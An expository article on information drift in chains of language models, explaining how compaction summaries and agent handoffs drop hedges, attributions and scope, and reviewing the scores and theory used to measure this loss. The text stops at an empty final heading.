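# Information drift and lost caveats when messages pass through chains of language models

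## What a message loses when language models pass it on

Information drift is the way a message changes as one writer after another retells it. Social scientists have long documented it among people, whose retellings grow simpler, more certain and less tied to their sources. Messages also drift when language models retell them. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts from model to model and found that names, places and other details that anchor the story tended to survive, while hedges, quotations and attributions dropped out.

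A claim is a single statement, considered apart from its context, that can be true or false. A hedge is a word or phrase that makes a claim less certain, such as "may" or "suggests". An attribution states who made the claim or where it comes from. "Caveat" is the broadest term and covers any qualification a reader needs to understand the claim correctly, whether a hedge, a limit on whom the claim covers or an admitted weakness in the evidence.

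### Why models write for other models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces another sequence. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms "context" for the model's input and "context window" for the longest input it can accept. An agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a model and executing the actions the model requests, such as opening a file or running a search. Each action adds to the text the model must read at the next call, and on a long task that text outgrows the window. Models also reason less well over long inputs, so problems start before the window is full.

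The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarizes the agent's working history and the summary replaces it. Most agents keep the full record in storage, so in principle they could write a fresh summary from it at every step. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost for a coding session of 800,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model with a 1,000,000-token window. A single user request would cost $13, with $8 for reading the history and $5 for writing a 100,000-token summary, and the writing alone would take about 26 minutes. Deployed agents therefore carry the old summary forward, and the next compaction summarizes text that includes it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, displays a warning that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

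The designers of compaction treat it as a message from one model to another. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the instruction that Codex gives the summarizing model: "Create a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task." According to the instruction, the summary should be concise and cover progress, key decisions, constraints, remaining steps and any critical data or references, but nothing in the list concerns how well established any of this is. The model that takes over first reads a short preface, which explains that another language model began the work and that the new model should build on it.

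Dividing work among models also leads to this situation. An orchestrator is a model that divides a task among subagents and combines their results. Each subagent does its part in its own context window and reports back. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes subagents that work through tens of thousands of tokens or more and return a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The arrangement is meant to shorten the material. Anthropic wrote in an account of its own research system, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that "the essence of search is compression." Orchestrators also send short messages to subagents. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build AI agents, the subagent that writes the code receives only what the orchestrator puts into each call.

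All of these are handoffs, in which one agent passes a written message or summary to the next, which works from it instead of the original material. Memory is a slower kind of handoff, in which an agent condenses what it learned in one session and reads the result in a later one. Chains also form without anyone planning them. Ghafouri and Ferrara give the example of news reports that one model condenses, a second rewrites and a third reformats for another audience, so that a person sees only the last version.

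### Drug X in three handoffs

Here is a constructed example. A user asks a research agent about treatments for high blood pressure. One subagent finds a preprint, which is a paper that its authors have posted before a journal's reviewers have assessed it, and writes this line in its notes:

> According to a preprint, drug X may lower blood pressure in adults with mild hypertension. In 48 people over eight weeks, the mean reduction was 4 mmHg (95% interval −1 to 9).

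Blood pressure fell by an average of 4 millimeters of mercury, the usual unit. The 95% interval, which is the range of average effects reasonably consistent with the data, runs from a rise of 1 to a fall of 9. Because this range includes zero, the trial is compatible with the drug having no effect, which is a good reason for the "may".

| Handoff | Message | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The subagent reports to the orchestrator | "In a preprint, drug X may lower blood pressure in adults with mild hypertension, by 4 mmHg on average over eight weeks." | Sample, interval |
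| 2. Compaction shortens the orchestrator's history | "Drug X may lower blood pressure by about 4 mmHg in adults with mild hypertension." | Source, duration |
| 3. The orchestrator briefs the subagent that writes the answer | "Drug X lowers blood pressure." | Hedge, population, size of the effect |

Each step can be defended. At the first, the orchestrator needed the finding, which is the average, and most people who have shortened an abstract have made the same cut. At the second, a long history had to fit into a short text, and the preprint is still in the stored record. At the third, the writer needed a premise, not a paragraph. Ghafouri and Ferrara gave the models in their chains this instruction: "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." Under such an instruction, there is good reason to keep the drug and the effect but little reason to keep an interval.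 An editor who compared only the second message with the third might object to the missing "may" but could not know how much had depended on it.

The order of the losses matters because the interval, which was the reason for the hedge, went first. Without it, the "may" looked like the routine caution of scientific prose, attached to a rather precise figure. The model at the third handoff then dropped the "may", which added little to the text it had received. No model judged that 48 people and eight weeks settle the matter, yet the final sentence is flatly certain and covers everyone, for as long as they take the drug. This is certainty inflation, a rise in expressed certainty from source to retelling with no new evidence. All seven qualifications are gone but the bare claim is intact, so a check on whether the last message still has the right subject would find nothing wrong.

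A single real summary can cause most of this loss. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The trial's original conclusion was that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg "was superior to placebo" in controlling blood sugar through 26 weeks among youths with type 2 diabetes. A summary by the model LLaMA 3.3 70B left out the dose, the comparison with placebo and the 26-week period, and called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such youths.

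Peters and Chin-Yee distinguish three grammatical changes that can broaden a result. A statement about a counted or specified group can become one about a whole category, the past tense, which ties a result to the people in the study, can become the present, and a description can become advice. "Drug X lowers blood pressure" shows the first two changes, and "Patients with hypertension should consider drug X" shows the third.

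### True, certain, calibrated, faithful

The last message about drug X may well be true. Its truth depends on the drug, and nothing in the chain of messages can change that. If a trial of 5,000 people finds next year that the drug does lower blood pressure, the message will have been true all along, but it will still have been a bad account of the preprint.

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds, and it depends on the wording alone. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast a sentence in which evidence suggests "that X may cause Y" with one whose writers "conclude that X causes Y". Both sentences propose the same link, but the second leaves no room for doubt. Belem and colleagues treat expressed certainty as separate from both truth and calibration.

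Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often such claims turn out to be true. It is a property of a set of claims, so it can't be judged from one sentence. Suppose there are a hundred drugs, each with evidence like that for drug X, and sixty turn out to work. A writer who called each one "60% likely to work" would be well calibrated. One who said flatly that each drug works would be wrong about forty of them, without having warned the reader that any might fail.

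Faithfulness describes how closely a retelling matches its source. Belem and colleagues use the term "epistemic faithfulness" for preserving the source's degree of certainty along with its content. Peters and Chin-Yee adopt a similar standard for scope. They take the original text as the baseline and don't assess whether its own generalizations were warranted. This restriction is sensible because it lets a researcher check a summary without first settling the medical questions.

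A message can have one of these four qualities and lack another. A model that repeats an overconfident press release word for word is faithful, but it also passes on the poor calibration. If the model adds a "may", calibration probably improves but faithfulness suffers. Some readers would welcome the change, but Peters and Chin-Yee would still count it as a fault if the user asked only for a summary. Their strictness makes practical sense in a chain, because a later agent cannot tell a correction from a mistake. Drift like that in the drug X example is primarily a failure of faithfulness, but it does harm through calibration, because the reader ends up surer than the evidence allows.

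### Omission, distortion, invention, changed status

Omission is the simplest change, and every summary omits something. It does harm when the next agent needs the missing piece to interpret or use the rest correctly. In one case from *AppSci-Bench*, an orchestrator asked a subagent to write a program for compliance review. The program would receive the text of each document in a field called "file_data", but the orchestrator mentioned the files without naming the field. The subagent's program looked under "content", "data" and "b64", so it never read the contract it was supposed to review. Anthropic warns of a similar hazard in compaction, where the importance of a detail may become clear only after the summary has dropped it.

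Distortion keeps the subject of a message but changes its meaning. Belem and colleagues show a radiology report that listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, as one of several possible explanations for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. When a small model, Qwen3 (8B), paraphrased the report, it attributed the enlargement to the disease. A message can be distorted even if no caveat disappears. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), a study of how unverified claims travel between agents, includes a handoff that reads "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." The handoff keeps the caveat but separates it from the claim it qualifies. A faithful version would have kept them in one sentence: another agent asserts that the action is authorized, and nobody has verified this.

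Invention adds a claim that the source does not contain. A message that drug X "lowers blood pressure with few side effects" would be an invention, because the note contained nothing about side effects. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, found a practical equivalent in compaction summaries. An entry contained an instruction to report a result, and the agent submitted a result as its answer to a task that did not call for one.

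The fourth change is harder to spot, because the words of the claim can stay exactly as they were. Evidence status is the kind of support a claim has: someone observed it, quoted it from a source, inferred it, guessed it or disputes it. Suppose the subagent had added a guess of its own, that drug X works by relaxing the blood vessels, and the next summary had listed this under "findings". The claim is the same and its standing is new. Min and Chen describe a user who asked an agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summarizing model recorded the next step as sending the friend the movie list. After compaction the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for. The plan was the summarizer's own interpretation, and the agent had no means of distinguishing it from something the user or the tools had established. (It is also a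 distortion of the request, and many real cases fit more than one of the four descriptions.)

Min and Chen collected 29 compaction instructions from widely used agent systems, and 21 ask for decisions or next steps, so a single summary mixes what the tools returned with what the summarizer supposed. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) documents a similar problem in memory, where stored hearsay lost its hedge and came to be presented as settled fact with no attacker involved. Agents that later read it relied on how confident the phrasing was and gave little weight to its source.

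### Why the last reader cannot tell

The final text often contains no trace of what was lost. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the handoff as a many-to-one projection, meaning that different states of doubt in the sender can produce the same message. If the sender writes down only its choice, a near tie between two options looks the same as an easy decision. The chain that began with a trial of 48 people ended in "Drug X lowers blood pressure", but a chain that began with a trial of 5,000 could end in the same sentence, so even a careful reader could not tell from it how large the trial was.

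Re-grounding, or giving the later agent the original source to check or work from, would separate them. This requires the original to survive, so *Context Cartography* (Wu and Gartner, 2026) distinguishes summarizing that archives the source from summarizing that destroys it. The later agent also needs some reason to look at the original.

A fluent summary gives a model little reason to return to the source. In *CliffCompaction*, Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) counted how often coding agents reopened files they had already read. When compaction cut out old material and left a visible gap, agents made between 3.8 and 5 more re-reads per task than agents with the full history. When a summary replaced the material, they made 2.35 more. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a plausible paraphrase makes agents less likely to return to the source. The lower count could instead mean that the summaries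 contained what the agents needed. But on another benchmark, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, agents working from summaries solved 55% of tasks and agents working from verbatim excerpts solved 61%, which is some evidence against that explanation.

People get no more warning than agents do that a retold message has changed. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study, human readers rated texts that models had retold a hundred times as more credible than the originals, but remembered the facts in them less well.

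## How loss is measured, claim by claim

A researcher who has both the source and the final text can find out what was lost, which the last reader in a chain cannot. The researcher splits both texts into claims, matches the claims, labels what happened to each, and scores the qualifications separately from the statements they qualify. A careless choice at any of these steps can hide a lost caveat.

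### Splitting, matching, labelling

Researchers usually have a language model split the text into claims. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the model selects a checkable sentence, rewrites it so that it makes sense alone, works out how its parts relate and then divides it. The rewriting is useful because "it fell by 4 mmHg" is unclear without the sentence before, but a model that rewrites a claim can drop a hedge, just as a summarizing model can. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) avoids this by having the model copy each claim word for word, so that the later check applies to what the text asserts, not to a version the model has silently corrected.

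Deciding where the qualifications should go is harder. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If the unit is the smallest possible statement, the date and the exclusion are separated from the figure. If the unit is the whole sentence, one wrong year makes all of it wrong. *TriQua* instead stores a base statement (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with a list of qualifiers, and counts the base and each qualifier as a separate unit. The qualifiers cover time, place, cause, sequence, provenance and "annotations" such as constraints. Attribution and scope fit easily into this list, but hedges have no category of their own, so measuring certainty requires adding one.

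*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) matches claims by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and pairing it with the closest claim on the other list. It lets several claims share a partner because one writer may put into two claims what another puts into five, and strict one-to-one matching would count three of the five as errors. The same reasoning applies to retellings, where one sentence often condenses several. A match establishes only that two claims concern the same thing, so their strength has to be compared separately.

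After matching, each claim in the source counts as kept, dropped or changed, and a claim that appears only in the retelling counts as added. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar scheme to compaction summaries. A model first reads the agent's full history, without seeing the summary, and lists the units of information the agent needs to continue. The lists average 27.9 units, and 16.5% of them concern what is confirmed, rejected, hypothesized or unresolved. The model then compares the summary with the fixed list. Across all summaries, it labelled 69.1% of units preserved, 25.3% omitted, 5.6% distorted and 0.1% uncertain.

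Two features of this procedure are worth copying. First, the list is made before the summary, so the summary cannot influence the choice of what matters. Second, the model must support its judgments with verbatim quotations, and a program rejects any quotation that does not occur in the cited text. Another label, "premature commitment", marks a hypothesis that was open in the history but stated as settled in the summary, with no new evidence. Chen and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand but do not report how often the human and the model agreed, so the error in the percentages is hard to estimate.

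### Drug X, scored

The note about drug X contains one core statement, that the drug lowers blood pressure, and seven qualifications. The table shows how many units of each kind remain after each handoff.

| Part of the note | Units in source | Handoff 1 | Handoff 2 | Handoff 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core: drug X lowers blood pressure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedge: "may" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution: a preprint | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
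| Scope: adults with mild hypertension; eight weeks | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Size and evidence: 4 mmHg; 48 people; the interval | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All units | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The core statement scores 100% throughout, and every other row ends at zero. The total is less useful than the rows because it counts the eight weeks and the "may" equally, and there is no obvious way to weight them.

"Dropped" can also mean losing a whole claim or only its hedge. If the third message had left out drug X altogether, the agent writing the answer would have known nothing about it and might have searched. Instead the message kept the claim but lost the "may", which made the claim stronger. A scorer should therefore record a dropped hedge twice, as a missing qualifier and as a changed claim, because counting only the missing word would hide the change from doubt to certainty.

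### What the common scores report

Older automatic scores counted the words a summary shared with a reference summary. Maynez and colleagues showed in 2020 that over 30% of machine summaries contained invented content, and that ROUGE, the standard word-overlap score, did not track faithfulness (recounted in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, 2026). Researchers next tried classifiers and automatic question-answering, but *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) reviews studies in which most of these scores correlated poorly with human judgments of factual errors.

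FActScore, from 2023, made the single claim the standard unit of measurement. It splits a text into short statements and reports the share that a reference source supports. Liu and colleagues point out that a text can score higher on this type of measure by making fewer claims. Its successors SAFE and VeriFact therefore also estimate recall, or how much of the relevant material a text covers. Recall matters even more for retellings than for original answers, because retellings mostly leave things out.

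**Embedding similarity** compares the embeddings of two whole texts, and a value near 1 means that they are close in meaning. Belem and colleagues had models edit scientific findings so that only the wording of certainty changed. The median similarity between the original and edited versions stayed close to 1, whether the edit strengthened or weakened the finding. Similarity also remained high after five successive rewrites of ordinary texts. A high score can confirm that a message is still about drug X and blood pressure, but it can't show whether the word "may" is still there.

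A text **entails** a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. In the usual entailment check, which *PrefixNLI* (2025) describes, a model judges whether the whole source entails each sentence of a summary, and the score is the share of sentences that pass. A perfect checker would reject "Drug X lowers blood pressure", because this does not follow from "may lower". But the score does not measure omissions, so the same checker would accept "A preprint reports that drug X may lower blood pressure", which follows from the note but leaves out the 48 people, the eight weeks and the interval.

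Actual checkers may also miss the strengthened claim. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 yes-or-no questions about words such as "might", "probably" and "must". Some questions tested whether a model would wrongly move from "might" to "probably", or from "probably" to certainty. Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions whose right answer was yes and its accuracy on those whose right answer was no. Only nine models beat chance, and most leaned toward one answer regardless of the logic. Most of the models had downloadable weights, so the strongest closed models could well do better, and answering questions about who will be at a party differs from checking a summary. Still, an entailment score depends on getting this kind of inference right.

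Measured loss also depends on the checker's instructions. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) calls for strict checking but accepts stylistic paraphrase and adds that "only factual content matters". A model could reasonably treat a missing "may" as a stylistic change. The rubric in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) requires a summary to keep a claim's "epistemic strength intact", but it treats methodology and the names of institutions as peripheral details that a faithful summary may omit, so a summary about drug X could leave out the 48 people and still count as faithful. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) at least has a separate label for evidence that seems to support a claim until missing conditions are considered, though its method does not solve that problem.

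**Claim recall** starts from the source and reports the share of its claims that the retelling covers. It is the only one of these scores that measures omission directly, but everything depends on the list. The last message about drug X scores 1 out of 8 on the full list and 1 out of 1 on a list with only the core statement. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) shows how much a small design choice can do. Alongside plain recall it defines a preservation score that divides the source's facts into main and supporting ones:

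preservation score = (main facts kept ÷ all main facts) × (1 − supporting facts kept ÷ all supporting facts)

The second factor lowers the score for each supporting fact that a summary keeps. This is reasonable if the aim is a short, focused summary. But if a scorer tags the core statement about drug X as main and the seven qualifications as supporting, the three messages score 0.29, 0.57 and 1.00, so the score rises at each handoff and the message with no caveats gets a perfect score.

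| Score | What it reports | Omission | Strengthened claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Closeness in overall meaning | Weakly | Hardly at all |
| Entailment by the source | Share of the retelling that follows from the source | No | Yes in principle, less surely in practice |
| Claim recall | Share of the source's claims that remain | Yes | Only if the hedge is on the list |

Liu and colleagues found that a strong model did better by checking a whole claim at once than by splitting it into parts, when the claims were short and the evidence was at hand. On a combined measure of accuracy, where 100 is perfect, direct checking scored 86.2 against 85.9 for their splitting method with one model, and 87.6 against 83.5 with another. The splitting method was too strict because it rejected a claim if any part was rejected. Checking the whole claim may be better for someone who wants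 only a verdict, but a verdict alone does not show which qualification was lost.

### Measuring a shift in certainty

Belem and colleagues measure the strengthening itself. Let c be the expressed certainty of a text, from 0 to 1. For one pair of texts, the shift is

δ = c(retelling) − c(source)

δ is positive when the retelling sounds surer than its source and negative when it sounds less sure. Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero, and Belem and colleagues split it into upward and downward shares. If 30 of 100 retellings sound surer than their sources and 15 sound less sure, the distortion is 45% and upward shifts are twice as common as downward ones. Averaging δ would hide most of this, because upward and downward shifts would partly cancel out.

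Nobody can read c directly from a text. One approach is to give each hedge a fixed value, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a table from psycholinguistic research that maps hedges to ranges of probability. But a writer can add certainty without changing a hedge, for instance by turning "these studies provide evidence" into "scientists have discovered". Classifiers trained to rate certainty can score a cautious sentence so high that a stronger version has almost no room to score higher. One that Belem and colleagues tested gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" the importance of a process and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. A language model that rated each text separately did no better, and the median difference between original and edited texts was about zero.

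Belem and colleagues estimate δ directly by having a judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two texts. The model receives them as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which is the original. It writes out its reasoning, then chooses one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed, because a text's position often biases a model's choice. If the two answers differ only in strength, the milder one counts. If they favor different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

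A trial of a simpler, three-answer version of the judge on deliberately edited pairs gives an idea of the judge's errors. This version recognized 99 of 100 weakened findings and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. Of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it rated 62 as ties, contradicted itself on 25, and reported a shift in 13, nine of them toward greater certainty. Even if the contradictions are counted as ties, about one in eight of these pairs looked distorted, so a small measured rate of distortion may be due entirely to the judge's errors.

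On real rewrites of scientific findings, the judge's verdict reversed in 7% to 18% of cases, depending on the task and the rewriting model. Belem and colleagues passed these cases to a stronger model, GPT-5.1, which called half of them ties and failed to settle another third. This supports treating these reversals as ties, but it also means that a better judge does not remove the ambiguity.

The size of the result also depends on the threshold. The main measure counts both "slightly" and "clearly" shifted claims. When Belem and colleagues counted only clear shifts, the distortion rate for news-style rewrites fell from 44–75% to 4–16%, although four of the five models still strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. An older classifier also gave lower rates than the judge but showed the same broad differences between tasks. The direction of drift and the comparison between tasks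 are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

### How far people agree

To check the judge against human readers, Belem and colleagues selected 240 pairs and recruited 138 people, of whom 129 passed the quality checks. Each person rated 20 pairs on the same five-point scale. Their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This was even though everyone had first passed a screening test by choosing the majority's answer in at least four of five examples.

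The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the human consensus, while the average person's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the consensus of the others. One call to the judge is therefore likely to predict how readers in general will take a sentence better than one randomly chosen reader would. But readers agree so little that a single reader is a weak baseline, and with a correlation of 0.47, the judge and the consensus still disagree on many pairs.

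Because agreement is low, a verdict on one pair is weak evidence that the retelling distorted anything, but a rate over several hundred pairs can still be informative because individual quirks tend to average out. Averaging would not remove a bias that the judge shares with most readers. If both respond more to a confident tone than to the stated evidence, the correlation between them will look good even though the measure is inaccurate.

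Much of the disagreement seems to come from small differences. Three of the researchers also labelled 150 of the edited pairs. Their agreement, on another scale that runs up to 1, was about 0.74 where the edit had strengthened or weakened the finding, but only about 0.22 where it was meant to leave certainty unchanged. People can tell "may cause" from "causes", but they disagree about whether "may serve" is any surer than "could function as", and there may be no right answer. It is fair to expect a chain of models to keep a "may", but not to preserve a degree of certainty that human readers can't agree on.

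Model judges also disagree with one another. Liu and colleagues had two large models look for misused qualifiers in the same material, and their agreement was only about 0.4 on a similar scale. High agreement is harder to reach when a fault is rare, as this one was, but adding a second judge from another company evidently does not guarantee reliable judgments.

The certainty measure is also not designed to detect a dropped interval. The first handoff about drug X kept the "may" but not the interval behind it, and a judge comparing that message with the note might well find no clear difference. For whole documents, the judge first looks for claims that both versions share and compares certainty only there, so a caveat in its own sentence can disappear without affecting the score. Belem and colleagues regard their document-level results as initial evidence because they have not yet validated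 this matching step against human readers.

### Three measures for a whole chain

All of these scores compare two texts. *Who Remembers What?* (Acharjee, Aich and colleagues, 2025) proposes three measures for a whole chain. It also presents TransTrace, a collection of 700 summary chains written by people, models or both. Below, S₀ is the original, S₁ is the first retelling and so on, and each measure is an average over all the retellings.

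The *Information Degradation Rate* is the average of 1 − BERTScore(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ). BERTScore compares two texts word by word using embeddings. If the first retelling scores 0.95 against the original and the second scores 0.78 against the first, the rate is (0.05 + 0.22) ÷ 2 = 0.135. The rate describes how much a typical step changes the text, but it compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose the first of five summaries drops every caveat and scores 0.70, and the other four copy it exactly. The rate is 0.30 ÷ 5 = 0.06. A chain that stopped after the first summary would have the same final text but a rate of 0.30. Because the measure relies on embeddings, it also misses changes to the word "may".

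*Meaning Preservation Entropy* uses a list of facts from the original and gives each fact a value p for how well it survives at each step. Each fact contributes −p log p, and the measure adds up these contributions at each step and averages the totals over the steps. Acharjee and colleagues read a high value as great uncertainty about what survives. But −p log p is zero both when p is 1 and when p is 0, so a completely lost fact scores as well as a fully preserved one, and the worst score goes to a fact with p of about 0.37. If each of the eight units in the drug X note counts as either present or absent, the entropy is zero at all three handoffs, even though seven of the units disappear. In practice p is a similarity score and seldom reaches 0 or 1, but below 0.37 the score still improves as a fact fades, so the measure should not be used to measure loss.

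The *Cascaded Hallucination Propagation Index* is the average of 1 − P(S₀ entails Sₕ) over all retellings, where P is a model's estimate of the probability that retelling h follows from the original. With estimates of 0.95 and 0.10 for two retellings, the index is (0.05 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.475. This is the soundest of the three measures because it compares every retelling with the original, and with a good entailment model it could detect a hedge that turned into a flat assertion. Despite its name, the index doesn't track an invented claim from one step to the next, so a single error repeated four times can score the same as four different errors. Like any entailment score, it also ignores omissions.

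The three measures can rank the same chains in contradictory ways. Acharjee and colleagues compared chains written only by humans with chains written only by one of five models. Of these six groups, the chains by the model Mistral-Saba had the best degradation rate but the worst entropy. To test whether the choice of embedding model mattered, they compared their scores with those from two alternatives and found correlations of 0.90 and 0.82. This tested whether the scores were stable, but they left for later work the question of whether the measures match what human readers would call lost meaning.

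## What theory predicts about repeated retelling

Some effects of repeated retelling follow from mathematics, whichever models do the retelling. Information theory limits how much of a message can survive a chain, and a theory of learning predicts that messages in long chains drift toward the retellers' existing biases. Neither theory predicts that hedges will be lost before names and figures.

### Information can only shrink

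Mutual information, written I(Y; M), is the number of bits that a message M reveals about some fact Y. One bit settles a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose one agent writes a message M₁ about Y, and a second agent, which sees only M₁, writes M₂. According to the data processing inequality,

I(Y; M₂) ≤ I(Y; M₁)

In words, the second message cannot reveal more about Y than the first did, however capable the second writer is.

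If each agent in a chain flips a yes/no answer 10% of the time, the message carries only 0.53 bits after one step, because the reader doesn't know which 10% of answers are wrong. After two steps, the answer is wrong if exactly one agent flipped it, which happens 18% of the time, and 0.32 bits remain. Three steps leave 0.20 bits, and ten leave less than 0.01.

The losses add up along the chain. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) writes the loss at step k as I(Y; Mₖ₋₁ | Mₖ), which is the information about Y that someone who had read the new message could still gain from the old one. The loss can be zero but never negative. In the example, the first three steps lose 0.47, 0.21 and 0.12 bits.

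The inequality allows a chain to lose nothing, as when every agent copies the text word for word. It also doesn't determine which content is lost. It holds separately for every choice of Y, such as the effect of drug X or the number of people in the trial, so a chain that kept the 48 people and dropped the drug would also satisfy it.

A model can inflate certainty without losing any information. If it always turned "suggests" into "shows" and "shows" into "proves", a reader who knew this could reverse the changes and recover the original wording. Most readers wouldn't know and would take the words at face value.

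The condition that the second agent sees only M₁ matters because an agent that looks up the trial, or remembers it from training, has another source of information about Y. Its message can then be more informative about Y than the one it received.

### A hedge that comes and goes

A small model shows how one kind of content might behave. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A claim is either hedged or flat. At each step, the retelling model drops an existing hedge with probability a, or adds one to a flat claim with probability b. If hₙ is the probability that the claim is hedged after n steps, then

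hₙ₊₁ = (1 − a)hₙ + b(1 − hₙ)

The first term represents hedges that survive, and the second represents new ones. Setting hₙ₊₁ equal to hₙ gives the long-run hedged share, b/(a + b). The distance from that share is multiplied by 1 − a − b at every step. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the long-run share is 0.25 and the multiplier is 0.6.

| Steps | Chance of a hedge if the source was hedged | Chance of a hedge if the source was flat |
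|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Long run | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The same habits therefore inflate certainty in hedged texts and soften assertive ones. Which effect dominates depends on the starting material. A batch of scientific claims that is 80% hedged falls to 37% after three steps, while a batch of advertising claims that is 10% hedged rises to 22%. An experiment that used only cautious sources would find the inflation but miss the softening. In a batch that starts at exactly 25%, the hedged share never changes, although 15% of the claims gain or lose a hedge at every step. The average shift in certainty would also be zero, which is another reason to count upward and downward shifts separately.

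As the two columns converge, whether a claim is hedged becomes weaker evidence about whether the source hedged it. Suppose half of the claims were hedged originally. After three steps, an unhedged claim has a 42% chance of having started out hedged. In the long run that chance rises to 50%, the same as for a claim picked at random, so the wording no longer gives any evidence about the source.

More careful models delay this but don't prevent it. If a is 0.03 and b is 0.01, a hedge survives three steps with probability 0.91. The long-run share is still 25%, and the gap between the current share and that value halves every 17 steps.

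Exact details are more easily lost than hedges, because a model can add a "may" that wasn't in its input but can't recover the fact that an interval ran from −1 to 9. For such details b is practically zero, so with a = 0.3 about a third survive three steps, 3% survive ten, and in the long run none do. The output of a long chain could therefore contain a fair number of hedges but none of the details that justified them.

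The model's weak point is its assumption that a and b stay constant. In the drug X example, the "may" became easier to cut once the interval was gone, so a increased along the chain. Instructions also vary between handoffs, and there is no reason to expect the same value of a from a compaction instruction and a request for a short answer.

### Chains of Bayesian learners

The formula for the long-run share also appears in linguistics. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) uses it for two competing languages, the simplest case of a general theory. In iterated learning, each learner hears examples from the previous learner, infers which language they came from and produces new examples for the next learner.

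The learners in the theory are Bayesian. Each has a prior P(h), a probability for every hypothesis h before any data arrive. After seeing data d, the learner moves to the posterior:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

Griffiths and Kalish suggest reading the prior as a measure of how much evidence a learner needs to adopt a hypothesis. In the main version of the theory, the learner picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its posterior probability. In a long enough chain, the probability that a learner holds a hypothesis therefore comes to equal that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard.

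The original data enter the chain once, while the prior acts at every step. Once the learners' hypotheses are distributed like the prior, another step changes nothing, because averaging the posterior over all the data such learners would produce gives back the prior:

Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h), summed over all d

Giving each learner more data slows the drift but does not change where it ends.

In their two-language example, the languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, each learner hears one example, and the prior favors the first language by 60% to 40%. After three learners, the starting language has little effect. Their formulas give the first language a probability of 63% if the chain started with it and 56% if it started with the other.

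The outcome changes if each learner always picks the most likely hypothesis instead of choosing at random. In the same example, the first language then ends up with 95%, as it would with any prior between 50% and 95%, so even a slight preference becomes almost universal. A language model that always chooses the most likely next word may resemble such a learner. If so, even a mild preference for flat statements could remove most hedges from a long chain. This is a guess based on an analogy, because the most likely next word is not the same as the most likely interpretation of a message.

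Griffiths and Kalish list their assumptions, and language models meet some of them only in special cases.

| Assumption | Chains of language models |
|---|---|
| All learners share one prior and one way of producing examples | Roughly true if one model repeats one instruction, false if models or tasks vary |
| Each learner receives only the previous learner's output | True in a strict relay, false if an agent can open the source or run a test |
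| Learners follow Bayes' rule and know how the previous learner produces its examples | Doubtful, since a model seldom knows what the previous one left out |
| Every state can be reached from every other | False for exact details, which do not come back once lost |

The third assumption is probably the one that most limits how well the theory applies to language models. A learner in the theory produces examples that reflect what it believes, but a model writing a summary also has a length limit and an instruction about what matters, so it leaves out things it has no doubt about. The final message would therefore reflect how models write as well as what they expect. It is also unclear what a language model's prior over messages is, and nobody can look it up before running the chain.

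Griffiths and Kalish extend their conclusion beyond languages to legends, religious concepts and social norms. For language models, it supports the modest prediction that a message relayed many times without access to the source will drift toward a form determined by the models and their instructions. Telephone-game experiments have found such attractors, which are states that retold texts move toward regardless of where they start. Whether the texts end up hedged or stated without caveats is an empirical question.

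### A team against one ideal reader

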